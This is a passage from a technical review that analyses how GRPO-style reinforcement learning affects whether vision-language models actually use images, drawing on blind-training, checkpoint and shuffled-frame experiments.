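An update that is right on average can still be wrong in a particular group. Suppose a group contains two answers based on looking, which each succeed with probability 0.6, and three guesses, which each succeed with probability 0.5. Both looks fail 16% of the time, and at least one guess succeeds 87.5% of the time, so both happen in 14% of groups. Counting every combination, guessing has the higher average reward in 38% of groups, and these push the model towards the worse strategy. Looking has the higher average in about 56%, and the rest are ties.

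Accidents are this common because most of the reward variance comes from luck. If the model looks 40% of the time, the total reward variance in this example is 0.2484. The difference between the strategies contributes π(1 − π)(p_L − p_G)² = 0.0024, or about 1%. The other 99% is variation within each strategy.

Later groups would correct these accidents if the model kept looking as often as before. But each accident makes the model look less often, so it collects less evidence about how well looking works. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They use the effect to explain why people and organisations can seem averse to risk when they are only repeating what worked.

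*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) comes closest to proving that learners prefer low variance. It studies ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. One option always pays 0, and the other pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. Although the expected payoffs are equal, the probability that the algorithm picks the safe option approaches one. After a run of bad draws, it rarely tries the risky option again, so the low estimate goes uncorrected, whereas after a run of good draws it keeps trying that option until the average comes back down. Reweighting the data to account for how likely each choice had been removed the bias.

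This doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, which keeps no running average for each strategy. On average, its update on a prompt is in the right direction, however rarely the model looks. But a model that has almost stopped looking may not sample enough looks in a finite run to benefit from this.

How strongly a model commits after a chance outcome depends on the baseline, the number subtracted from the reward before each update. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compares baselines slightly above and slightly below the one that minimises noise in the gradient. Both produce equally noisy gradients. With the lower baseline, though, the model tends to repeat whatever it has just tried, which the paper calls committal behaviour, while the higher one makes it more likely to try something else, so noise alone doesn't explain early commitment. Under natural policy gradient, a variant that measures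 steps by how much they change the model's probabilities, the minimum-noise baseline can lead to a worse final policy, while some larger baselines guarantee the best one.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures commitment by how quickly the probability of all other options would shrink if the model sampled the same option forever. Subtracting the expected reward slows this down and, in the setting the paper studies, ensures that training reaches the best policy. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which estimates the expected reward. If a group consists of five correct guesses, this subtraction leaves the model unchanged, whereas without it all five guesses would become more likely. GRPO therefore avoids committing early to guesses just because every answer in the group was correct, but when a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, it can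 still reinforce guesses that were right by luck.

Noise can also accumulate without favouring either strategy. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, analyse a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with the same reward for every one. The average change in its parameters is zero, but they prove that the expected entropy of its answers (a measure of their variety) still falls, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function. They also saw entropy fall when they gave every sample a reward of −1, which one might expect to spread the answers out.

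In this process, each answer's probability stays approximately the same on average. If that held exactly, and the model eventually settled on a single strategy, a model that began by looking 10% of the time would end up always looking in 10% of runs and always guessing in the other 90%. Guessing would win more often only because it was more common at the start. GRPO doesn't update when all rewards in a group are equal, so this calculation only loosely describes how noise from groups with mixed rewards could affect the model when the strategies are tied.

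### When the best strategy becomes rarer

The best strategy can also become less likely without sampling noise. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that REINFORCE, the basic method behind GRPO, can push the probability of the best response close to zero while expected reward keeps rising. They call this coverage collapse.

A small example with exact gradients shows how the best option can lose probability. Suppose careful looking is always right, guessing is right 90% of the time, and the model sometimes fails to finish its answer. As before, each option's score changes by its probability times its reward minus the average, which is 0.73 here:

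| Strategy | Average reward | Probability | Change in score | Probability after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful looking | 1.0 | 0.10 | +0.027 | 0.097 |
| Guessing | 0.9 | 0.70 | +0.119 | 0.741 |
| Unfinished answer | 0.0 | 0.20 | −0.146 | 0.162 |

Expected reward rises to 0.76, but careful looking becomes slightly less common. Looking earns the highest reward, but guessing starts out seven times as common, so the score for guessing rises faster. This can happen only if there is a third, worse strategy for the other two to gain from. In the two-strategy model, looking always gains if it succeeds more often.

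In the case that Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct, the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. During training, that probability becomes exponentially small, and recovery takes exponentially many steps as the required accuracy gets stricter. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve much also lets the best response become rare. To fix this, they apply a strong penalty but regularly reset its reference point to the latest version of the model.

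The theorem uses a constructed problem with a single prompt to show that collapse is possible. It doesn't show how often collapse occurs in practice, although the researchers expect it in more complex training too. For perceptual grounding, this means that reward can rise while the model becomes less likely to use the most reliable way of reading images.

### Choosing prompts by their variance

Some developers deliberately train on prompts with high reward variance. Leng, Wang and colleagues do this for vision-language models in *MMR1*. They sample 32 answers to each question, compute the share P that are correct, and score the question mainly by P(1 − P), with a smaller term for how much the written solutions differ. They draw half of each batch according to this score and the other half at random, and update the scores as the model changes.

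They prove that the expected improvement from one step is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance, assuming that the squared gradient is at least some fixed multiple of that variance. This assumption fails for the choice between two equally good strategies. If looking and guessing both succeed half the time, reward variance is at its maximum of 0.25, but the gradient with respect to θ is zero. High variance can still help the model get better at looking.

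The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.4 on five benchmarks of mathematics, logic and chart reading, compared with 55.0 for Qwen2.5-VL of the same size. Its training also included supervised fine-tuning on about 1.6 million worked examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of prompts. The scores also don't measure how much the model relies on the image.

Selecting prompts this way could strengthen or weaken grounding. If a fixed guess is always right on a question, P = 1, so P(1 − P) is zero and the question mostly drops out of training. Questions on which the fixed guess is always wrong also mostly drop out, and those are where the model most needs the image. The random half of the batch keeps some of them in, but the model learns nothing from them until it samples a correct answer.

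Ordinary GRPO already makes a similar selection, since it ignores groups whose answers all score the same. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that this selection is a strength. They call a training example easy if all eight sampled answers are right, hard if all eight are wrong, and medium otherwise. With reinforcement learning, the model then learns mainly from medium examples, whose rewards vary most. We would expect the opposite if training favored low variance.

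To test whether the selection matters, they used supervised fine-tuning on each kind of example separately. The tasks were visual: naming the object in a photograph, and drawing a box around an object that a phrase describes. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL:

| Training examples | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) |
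|---|---|---|
| Easy | +0.96 | +2.05 |
| Medium | +7.26 | +1.35 |
| Hard | +7.08 | −14.07 |

Training on hard examples improved accuracy on familiar photographs but greatly reduced it on drawings and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. Medium examples gave the same improvement without the reduction. If the same is true of reinforcement learning, ignoring prompts with no reward variance may protect perception. But Lu and colleagues didn't change which prompts reinforcement learning used, so their experiment shows only that this selection could explain why reinforcement learning generalises better.

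### Comparing visual steps with textual ones

Variance can also distort training within a single answer if the reward scores each step separately. *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward for steps that make the model more confident in the correct answer. An earlier version of the method puts the scores of all steps from a group of answers on one scale, from lowest to highest. In a sample of answers with labelled steps, only 31.4% of steps described the image, so textual reasoning largely sets the scale.

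Suppose textual steps score between −4 and 6, and visual steps between 0 and 1. If both are rescaled together to run from 0 to 1, the worst visual step gets 0.4 and the best gets 0.5, so a good reading of the image gets only slightly more reward than a bad one. If visual steps are rescaled separately, the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1.

Yoon and colleagues separate the steps automatically by comparing the probability the model gives each step with the real image and with a blank white one. If the real image makes a step much more probable, the method classifies it as visual. These classifications agreed with the labels 76.2% of the time. Scaling the two kinds of step separately raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 52.2 with a shared scale to 52.9, while splitting the steps at random gave 52.3. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 44.4 with a shared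 scale, 45.2 with separate scales and 44.1 with the random split.

The gains are small, but the random split suggests that they come from distinguishing visual steps, not just from using two scales. The problem doesn't arise in the same form with ordinary GRPO, which gives every step of an answer the same advantage.

### Changing variance without changing the average

A direct test of the safety argument would change the reward variance of looking and guessing while keeping their average rewards equal. This would need graded or random rewards, because under a strictly right-or-wrong check the average reward determines the variance.

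Graded rewards also add a complication that right-or-wrong rewards avoid, because GRPO can favour one of two strategies that have the same average reward. Suppose a safe strategy always earns 0.8, and a risky one earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.8. In a group with one risky answer and four safe ones, the risky answer's advantage is +2 if it earns 1 and −2 if it earns 0. It gains 0.2 over the safe answers when it succeeds and loses 0.8 when it fails, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two advantages equal in size. The risky answer's average advantage is therefore 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = +1.2, and GRPO favours the risky strategy. If the risky strategy instead earns 1 only 20% of the time and the safe one always earns 0.2, the average advantage is −1.2 and GRPO favours the safe strategy. In groups like these, GRPO favours the strategy that beats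 the other more often, so lower variance can help or hurt a strategy.

Models that learn to locate objects are often trained with a graded reward, based on the overlap between the model's box and the correct one. In *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared two models built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The one trained on reasoning tasks came to predict each next word with high confidence, while the one trained to draw boxes stayed much less certain, particularly about object names and coordinates. The researchers attribute this partly to the many slightly different boxes that earn almost the same reward, which keeps any single answer from taking all the probability. The models also differed in their tasks and data, so the reward may not be the only cause.

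The nearest existing experiment is in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They trained text models on human preferences and adjusted the rewards in each group of eight answers to make the variance as large as possible. The adjustment preserves the ranking and the average, weighted by each answer's probability under the starting model. For example, four equally probable answers with rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 would get 1, 1, 0 and 0, which keeps the average at 0.5 but raises the variance from 0.025 to 0.25. Over four runs with each of two reward models, GRPO with this adjustment learned faster than ordinary GRPO.

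The result is harder to interpret than it looks, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any change that only stretches the rewards. In the example, the spacing between answers changes, with the advantages going from 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26 to 1, 1, −1 and −1. The experiment also measures the speed of learning, not which of two strategies wins.

No known experiment has made this comparison for looking and guessing. One could be built from pictures like the boy's sum, where the answer reveals whether the model used the text or the image. The researchers would start with a model that gives each answer about half the time, and pay both answers the same average reward under several conditions:

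- Both answers always earn 0.5.
- The image answer earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the text answer always earns 0.5.
- The text answer earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the image answer always earns 0.5.

Any other answer would earn 0. After training, the researchers would count how often the model gives the image answer across many runs, because a single run could drift either way by chance. If training favours low variance, the image answer should become rarer in the second condition and more common in the third, compared with the first. Repeating the runs without dividing by the standard deviation, and with larger groups, would show whether an effect came from GRPO's normalisation or from small samples. Further runs could start with the image answer at 10%, to test whether a strategy's initial rarity matters more than its variance.

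## Experiments that remove the images during training

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens habits that don't depend on the image, it should work nearly as well without images. Researchers have tested this with blind training, in which they train copies of a model on blank images, images from other questions, or no images. They then compare these copies with a normally trained one, giving every copy real images at test time.

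### Geometry problems without the diagrams

Ye and colleagues ran this comparison on Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL for 100 steps of GRPO on 1,288 problems, with the vision encoder frozen and a reward only for correct answers, and tested it on 601 others. Besides real images, grey rectangles and no image, they tried replacing each diagram with a caption, which the untrained model wrote without seeing the question. They trained each version three times with different random seeds. The first row gives the untrained model's accuracy, and the others give the average change:

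| Trained with | Real image at test | Grey image at test | No image at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.175 | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| Real images | +0.238 | +0.019 | +0.036 |
| Captions | +0.171 | +0.024 | +0.037 |
| No images | +0.137 | +0.015 | +0.044 |
| Grey images | +0.125 | +0.014 | +0.032 |

When tested on real diagrams, the model trained without images gained 57% as much as the model trained normally, and the model trained on grey images gained 52% as much. The three runs with grey images ranged from 48% to 55%.

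The 7-billion-parameter model recovered an even larger share of the gain when trained on grey images. It got 141 of the 601 answers right before training, 290 after ordinary training and 257 after training on grey images. Training on grey images therefore added 116 correct answers, 78% of the 149 that ordinary training added. The 95% interval for this share is 64–92%, but it doesn't cover variation between runs, and Ye and colleagues trained this model only once per condition.

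The 3-billion-parameter model may not have learned the remaining 48% from the diagrams. Removing the images also makes correct answers rarer, and GRPO gets a signal about correctness only from groups that mix right and wrong answers. At the untrained model's accuracies, if every question had the same success rate, about 62% of groups of five would be mixed with real images and about 38% with grey ones. Both figures are lower in practice because success rates differ between questions. A blind run therefore gets less feedback in 100 steps, and it might close more of the gap if it ran longer.

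The same models took the paired tests, which require reading coordinates from two versions of a plot. When an arrow marked the point, the 3-billion-parameter model's pair accuracy started at 0.320 and rose by 0.143 after ordinary training and by 0.138 after training on grey images. The encoder was frozen and the grey images contained nothing to read, so the language model must have become better at using visual tokens it already received, or at reporting what it read from them.

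Results differed on the task of finding a named point without an arrow. Ordinary training changed pair accuracy by +0.018, less than the threshold Ye and colleagues had set beforehand for counting a change. Training on grey images lowered it by 0.028 (95% interval −0.055 to −0.002). This is a small loss of perception, though a 400-step run with real images produced a larger one.

The three grey-trained models also made similar mistakes. Each failed on 45–51 of the 600 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of these pairs were the same for all three. All three misread 40 of the images in these shared pairs, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of those images, often one unit too high or with the sign reversed. For 29 of these 39 images, at least one model trained on real images also gave that wrong answer, so the lack of images during training probably didn't cause most of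 these mistakes.

After ordinary training, the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, improved at finding named points by 0.035 (interval 0.013 to 0.058). After training with grey images, it improved by 0.012, which is compatible with no change. It may therefore have learned a little about locating points from the real diagrams.

### Wrong images and missing text

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, trained the same two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K with three kinds of damaged data. They replaced every image with a blank one, swapped in a random image from the dataset, or kept the image and deleted the question and its conditions from the text. These are the average scores on four benchmarks of visual mathematics, with images and text intact:

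| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Normal GRPO | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Random images | 42.45 | 54.23 |
| Text removed | 42.34 | 53.51 |

The smaller model gained 50–54% as much from damaged data as from normal data, close to the share that Ye and colleagues found. The larger model had its best average when trained on random images.

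That lead of 0.71 points is weak evidence that wrong images are better than right ones. It comes from two of the four benchmarks, and normal training did slightly better on the other two. MathVista, one of the four, has 1,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, as large as the difference between the two models on that benchmark. It is safer to conclude that normal training added only 2.6 points at this size, and that using the correct images made no visible difference to that gain.

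Training with blank images also worked on two other datasets. With MMR1-V0, a set of 7,000 varied visual mathematics problems, the smaller model averaged 48.23 after training with real images and 46.78 after training with blank ones, and the larger model averaged 55.31 and 54.79. With CLEVR, a set of questions about simple coloured shapes, such as how many there are, the smaller model averaged 43.24 after normal training and 42.24 after blank-image training, and the larger model averaged 51.93 and 52.37.

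The strangest result is perhaps the one from CLEVR, whose questions about coloured shapes contain hardly any mathematics. The smaller model still gained 2.5 points on mathematics benchmarks after training on these questions without the images. It more likely picked up a general habit, such as working through a problem in order or finishing with a clear answer, than any knowledge of geometry.

### The models still use the image at test

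Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes models rely more heavily on textual priors. Their own results with blank images at test don't fit that well. These are averages over the same four benchmarks, for models trained on Geometry3K:

| Model | Real images | Blank images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 39.72 | 23.82 | 15.90 |
| 3B, normal GRPO | 44.74 | 26.12 | 18.62 |
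| 3B, blank-image GRPO | 42.25 | 25.45 | 16.80 |
| 7B, untrained | 50.89 | 29.20 | 21.69 |
| 7B, normal GRPO | 53.52 | 30.68 | 22.84 |
| 7B, blank-image GRPO | 53.15 | 31.54 | 21.61 |

After normal GRPO, removing the image lowered both models' accuracy by more points than it had before training, so by this measure they depended on it more. The proportion lost hardly changed, with the smaller model keeping 60% of its accuracy without images before training and 58% afterwards. Neither measure suggests that the model had stopped using the images. The smaller model gained 5.0 points with images and only 2.3 without them, so more than half of its improvement appeared only when images were provided.

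The Geometry3K results of Ye and colleagues show the same pattern more clearly. After training on grey images, the smaller model improved by 0.125 when tested with real diagrams but by only 0.014 with grey ones. The gap between its scores in the two tests more than doubled, from 0.085 to 0.196, although it had seen no real diagrams during training.

Blind training can raise accuracy on questions with diagrams by improving reasoning alone. Suppose a model reads a diagram correctly 60% of the time and, when it does, reasons correctly 30% of the time. It answers 18% of the questions correctly. If blind training raises the second figure to 50%, the model answers 30% correctly, though it reads diagrams no better than before. Without the diagram, the model has little information to reason from, so accuracy barely changes. The 60%, 30% and 50% are invented, but the resulting accuracies are close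 to the observed 0.175 and 0.300. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that reinforcement learning mainly improved reasoning and its connection to vision, while visual ability itself did not rise steadily.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, report what looks like the opposite result. They used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on ViRL39K, a larger collection of questions with images. According to their description, removing the images at test time lowered the trained model's average score on six benchmarks only from 62.0 to 58.3. Before this training, the model scored 43.0 with images.

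This is hard to reconcile with the 22.84-point drop that Zhang and colleagues measured, even allowing for the different training data. In one published example, a question about a bar chart of sales, the answer labelled "text only" lists the same sales figures as the answer given with the chart. Gao and colleagues call these figures hallucinated, but a model that couldn't see the chart would be unlikely to produce the right numbers unless it had memorised the question. The results would make more sense if the images had been missing during training but present at test. The text-only model would then have recovered 81% of the normal gain, close to the 78% in the Geometry3K experiment. As it stands, the result is poor evidence that trained models ignore images.

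### Where the gain comes from

The most obvious explanation is that training improves reasoning in text, which also helps with visual problems. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this on MathVerse, a benchmark that presents the same problems with varying amounts of information in the text. Normal GRPO improved the larger model's score by 4.95 points on the versions with the most text and by 0.76 to 1.90 points on the others. Blank-image training improved it by 3.94 points on the versions with the most text and changed it by between −0.76 and 1.40 points on the others.

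Training on text alone can also raise visual scores. *Magistral* (2025), a report from Mistral, describes reinforcement learning on text-only data for models that already had vision encoders. Their scores rose by 5%, reaching 70%, on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, and by 12%, reaching 52.1%, on a harder version in which the question is part of the picture. *VOLD* (2025) combined text-only GRPO with imitation of a stronger text model, and the reasoning of the resulting 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL also transferred to visual benchmarks.

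A physics experiment separates reasoning from reading more directly. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, wrote each test problem in four versions, moving the information step by step from the text into the image. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on about 8,000 other physics questions, using a close relative of GRPO, with either real or black images:

| Training | All information in text | Everything in the image |
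|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Real images | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Black images | 20.9% | 13.0% |

The text version gained more than the fully pictorial version in both runs, and black images did slightly better than real ones. This suggests that the model hadn't mainly learned to read diagrams, since the fully pictorial version should then have gained most. But on two other physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench, the same model gained clearly more from real images.

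Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reason from questions it can't properly answer because it sometimes guesses the missing information correctly, and the reward then reinforces sound reasoning along with the guess. Suppose a guessed value is right 15% of the time and that, when it is, careful reasoning succeeds 60% of the time and careless reasoning 30%. Careful answers are then rewarded 9% of the time and careless ones 4.5%, so training favours careful reasoning even though more than 90% of answers fail. If the model instead had a diagram that it read correctly 60% of the time, the rates would be 36% and 18%. Training would still favour careful reasoning, but the difference between the rates would be four times as large.

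The larger model guessed correctly more often before blind training began. On Geometry3K with blank images, its accuracy rose from 9.7% to 14.1% during blind training, while the smaller model's rose from 7.6% to 10.4%. Zhang and colleagues think the higher starting accuracy explains why larger models benefit more from blind training. Another possibility is that the larger model already read diagrams better, so it had less to gain from seeing them in training. Neither model seems to have learned to guess especially well, since blind training gave little or no advantage over normal training when the test images were blank.

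**Answer format.** A correct answer earns reward only if the checking program can find it, so a model may score higher just by learning to state its answers clearly. On 104 of the 601 Geometry3K questions, the program could find no answer in the 3-billion-parameter model's response before training. These questions account for roughly 30% of the gain from training with real images and a third of the gain from training with grey ones. On the other 497, the gain was 0.200 with real images, 0.107 with no images and 0.101 with grey images. Training without images therefore produced 54% of the real-image gain, and training with grey images produced 51%. These shares are almost the same as on the full test, so blind training taught the model more than how to produce a readable answer. Ye and colleagues caution that the split doesn't measure how much of the gain is due to format, because a response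 can contain a findable answer without following the requested layout.

As another check, Xiang and colleagues counted only the gains that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL made after its format score had reached 90%. On MMK12, a school mathematics test, the model gained another 21.2 points when trained with real images and 19.1 when trained with black ones. On the part of MathVerse that depends most on the image, the gains were 9.6 and 3.9. Once the model had learned the format, real images therefore made a large difference on this part of MathVerse but almost none on MMK12.

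**Questions that don't need the image.** If a training question can be answered from its text alone, removing the image does little harm. Such questions are common in ViRL39K. Ye and colleagues found that without the images, Google's Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on the free-form questions, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. After training on ViRL39K with grey images, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL improved by 0.149 even when the test images were also grey. With Geometry3K, the same improvement was only 0.014, so questions that don't need the image can explain much less there.

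Xiang and colleagues tried to keep only questions that needed the image, using GPT-5-mini to select them, and training without images still worked. They point out that a set of questions can contain useful patterns even if no single question can be solved without its image. Answer options, typical answer sizes and standard formulas make some answers more likely than others. When they deleted the answer options from the mathematics questions, the gain from training without images shrank. In physics, no single kind of text accounted for the gain.

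Deleting all the text as well as the images almost eliminated the effect. The 4-billion-parameter model's best blind gain on MathVerse was 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted, but nearly zero with all of it deleted. Zhang and colleagues' text-removal runs still produced gains, which is consistent with this result because those runs kept the diagrams, and many geometry diagrams show both the given values and the unknown. The model apparently needs some part of a problem to reason about, but either the text or the image can supply it. On plots that Ye and colleagues designed so that the text contained no clues to the answer, blind training produced essentially no gain in finding the right point.

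All the blind-trained models in these experiments are Qwen models. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, so part of the gain from blind training may come from behaviors that almost any reinforcement learning produces in these models. Repeating the blank-image runs with random rewards, and with models from other families, would show how large that part is.

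## Measurements taken along a training run

The blind-training experiments compare a model before and after training, so they can miss an ability that the model gains early and loses later. To catch such losses, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and give each copy the same test. Three studies have done this during ordinary training with rewards for correct answers. One found that a model got worse at reading plots. The other two, both on video, measured how much a model's answers or its confidence depended on the video, and these measurements are more open to interpretation.

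### A long run on geometry problems

Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K for 400 steps, four times as long as in their blind-training comparison, with real images throughout. They did this twice with different seeds. At each checkpoint they measured accuracy on the 601 test problems, and pair accuracy at finding a named point in a plot without an arrow and reading its coordinate:

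| Step | Geometry, run 1 | Geometry, run 2 | Named points, run 1 | Named points, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.477 | 0.465 |
| 150 | 0.463 | 0.446 | 0.465 | 0.468 |
| 200 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.447 |
| 300 | 0.464 | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.400 |
| 400 | 0.436 | 0.453 | 0.407 | 0.413 |

Pair accuracy rose slightly at first, then fell. It ended 0.048 below its level before training in one run (95% interval 0.017 to 0.082) and 0.042 below in the other (0.005 to 0.078), a net loss of 29 and 25 of the 600 pairs, respectively. Ye and colleagues call this decline "grounding corrosion". A model can't pass this test by always giving the same answer, so the lower score means that it found or read the points less reliably.

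The geometry score also fell after peaking at step 200, by 0.047 in one run and 0.043 in the other, although it stayed far above its starting level. So in the second half of training the model got worse at unseen problems of the kind it was being trained on, which looks more like general over-training than a trade of perception for reward. The rise and fall resembles the curves from studies of learned reward models. Repetition may also have contributed, because training used 512 questions per step, or 204,800 in total, drawn from only about 3,000 problems, so each problem appeared dozens of times.

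The averages also hide changes in individual answers. Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, the geometry score hardly changed, but 70 of the 601 answers went from wrong to right and 67 went from right to wrong.

Ye and colleagues point out that they can't isolate a cause, because the long runs differ from the 100-step runs in more than length. In the long runs, they also trained the vision encoder, left the problems unfiltered and rewarded answer format. At step 100 these changes had made little difference to pair accuracy, which averaged 0.473 with the frozen encoder and was 0.477 and 0.465 in the long runs. Nobody has run the frozen-encoder version for 400 steps, so the trainable encoder could still be responsible for what happened later.

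The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, by contrast gained 0.035 on this test after ordinary training, as the previous section described, and 0.038 on a fresh set of 600 pairs. But this was a single run of 100 steps, and at that point the smaller model was also still slightly above its starting level. These gains therefore don't show that larger models avoid the later loss.

### The same mistakes in separate runs

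The three grey-trained copies of the smaller model mostly lost the same pairs. Of the 59 pairs that at least one copy lost, all three lost 39, an overlap of 0.661. Random sets of the same sizes would overlap by 0.011 on average.

Random sets are a weak comparison, though, because they treat every pair the untrained model solved as equally easy to lose. If it had solved 60 of them only narrowly, and each run lost a random 48 of those, all three runs would share about 31 of the nearly 60 pairs lost in at least one run, an overlap of about 0.52. Much of the agreement could therefore come from narrowly solved pairs that almost any further training would disturb.

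The wrong answers fit this explanation. In 14 of the 39 cases where all three copies gave the same wrong answer, they answered 1 when the correct answer was −1. In 20 of the 39, all three models trained on real images made the same mistake. So training seems to have repeatedly disrupted the same fragile readings, with or without images. This is a loss of perception, but different from learning to ignore the plot.

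### Answers that survive shuffled frames

Xu's video experiment follows the early part of training much more closely. He kept the vision encoder frozen and tested checkpoints on 640 five-option NExT-QA questions about the order or progression of events. As described earlier, the share of answers that survive shuffled frames rose from 0.75–0.78 to about 0.91. It rose between about steps 16 and 24, then remained high. In a second run with another seed, the share rose over the same steps and reached 0.90. With 640 questions, the standard error of each figure is below 0.02, so sampling noise can't explain the rise.

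Xu concludes that the model stopped using the video and began to answer from language priors. But shuffling changes only the order of the frames, so a model that finds the answer in a single frame will give the same answer whether or not they are shuffled, even though it is using the video.

*Lost in Time* (2024) tested Tarsier, a 34-billion-parameter model, on NExT-QA, where chance accuracy is 20%. The model answered 79.0% of questions correctly with the video, 71.3% with one random frame and 47.6% with the text alone. Removing the video therefore lowered accuracy by about 31 points, while shuffling its frames lowered it by 0.5 points. Xu chose questions about order, which should depend on frame order more than the dataset as a whole does. Even so, before the rise began, shuffling the frames left about three quarters of his model's answers unchanged.

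Many other models behave this way even when the people testing them did no reinforcement learning. In *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o did better on NExT-QA with shuffled frames, and in *What Happens When* (2025), two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks. Sometimes the frame order carries information that the model fails to use. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL's accuracy stayed at about 55% when clips of facial expressions were shuffled, while specialised vision models lost a great deal of accuracy.

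If many questions don't depend on order, the share of unchanged answers can rise because the model improves. Suppose order never matters, and the model can answer 70% of the questions. On the rest it picks one of five options at random, separately for the ordered and the shuffled video. Its answer then stays the same on 76% of the questions: the 70% it can answer, plus a fifth of the other 30%. If training raises the share it can answer to 89%, the unchanged share becomes 91%. This is as large a rise as Xu observed, even though the model uses the video as much as before.

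The real model's accuracy after training was 0.82, so it must also have repeated some wrong answers. Xu does not report its accuracy before the rise, so it is unclear how many of the newly stable answers were also newly correct.

*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) uses a better measure for this purpose, accuracy with ordered frames minus accuracy with shuffled ones. It counts only changes that affect whether the answer is right. To test whether a model uses the video at all, removing the relevant frames works better than shuffling them. In *Moment-Video* (2026), shuffling lowered three recent models' scores by 2.4 to 7.9 points, while deleting the frames that showed the key event lowered them by 7.7 to 15.0 points on a subset of the questions.

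### Penalising answers that don't change

Xu tried two sizes, λ = 1 and λ = 2, of his penalty for correct answers that survive shuffling. He also reports how often the model gave such answers on the test questions, so we can divide all the answers into four groups:

| λ | Unchanged | Accuracy | Right, unchanged | Right, changed | Wrong, unchanged | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
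| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

With the strongest penalty, the unchanged share fell by 0.43 and accuracy fell by 0.27. Xu takes this as a sign that the penalty removed accuracy inflated by shortcuts and left accuracy based on the video. The results look less favourable when split into the four groups. Right answers that stayed right after shuffling fell by 40 points, right answers that became wrong after shuffling rose by 13, and answers that were wrong to begin with rose by 27. For each correct answer that came to depend on frame order, about two others became wrong.

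Even those 13 points may not reflect better use of order. Each question has one correct option, so if shuffling the frames changes a right answer, the new answer must be wrong. If it changes a wrong answer, the new one may be right. The accuracy advantage of ordered frames over shuffled ones therefore lies between −0.01 and 0.04 without a penalty, and between −0.18 and 0.17 with the strongest penalty. The penalty could have taught the model to use the order, or it could just have made its answers less stable.

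The reward could cause instability. Suppose the model can answer a training question from any single frame, and answers it correctly on the shuffled video with probability q. A right answer on the ordered video then earns 1 − λq on average, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The wrong answer earns more once q exceeds 0.45 with λ = 2, or 0.9 with λ = 1. Both values of λ therefore train the model to answer incorrectly on questions it reliably gets right in any frame order.

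Xu also tested whether the penalty's timing matters. He took checkpoints from the unpenalised run and trained each for 50 more steps with λ = 1. The unchanged share ended at 0.60 when he started before the rise and at about 0.74 to 0.78 when he started during it. When he started after the rise, it stayed between 0.78 and 0.88. He infers that there is a critical window for intervening, before the shortcut is established.

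The final levels exaggerate the difference because the runs started from different levels. The early run fell by about 0.16 from roughly 0.76, and the late one by between 0.03 and 0.13 from roughly 0.91. The run with the same penalty from the first step is also hard to reconcile with a critical window, because its unchanged share still climbed to about 0.89 before it fell to 0.67. Each of these conditions has only one run, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

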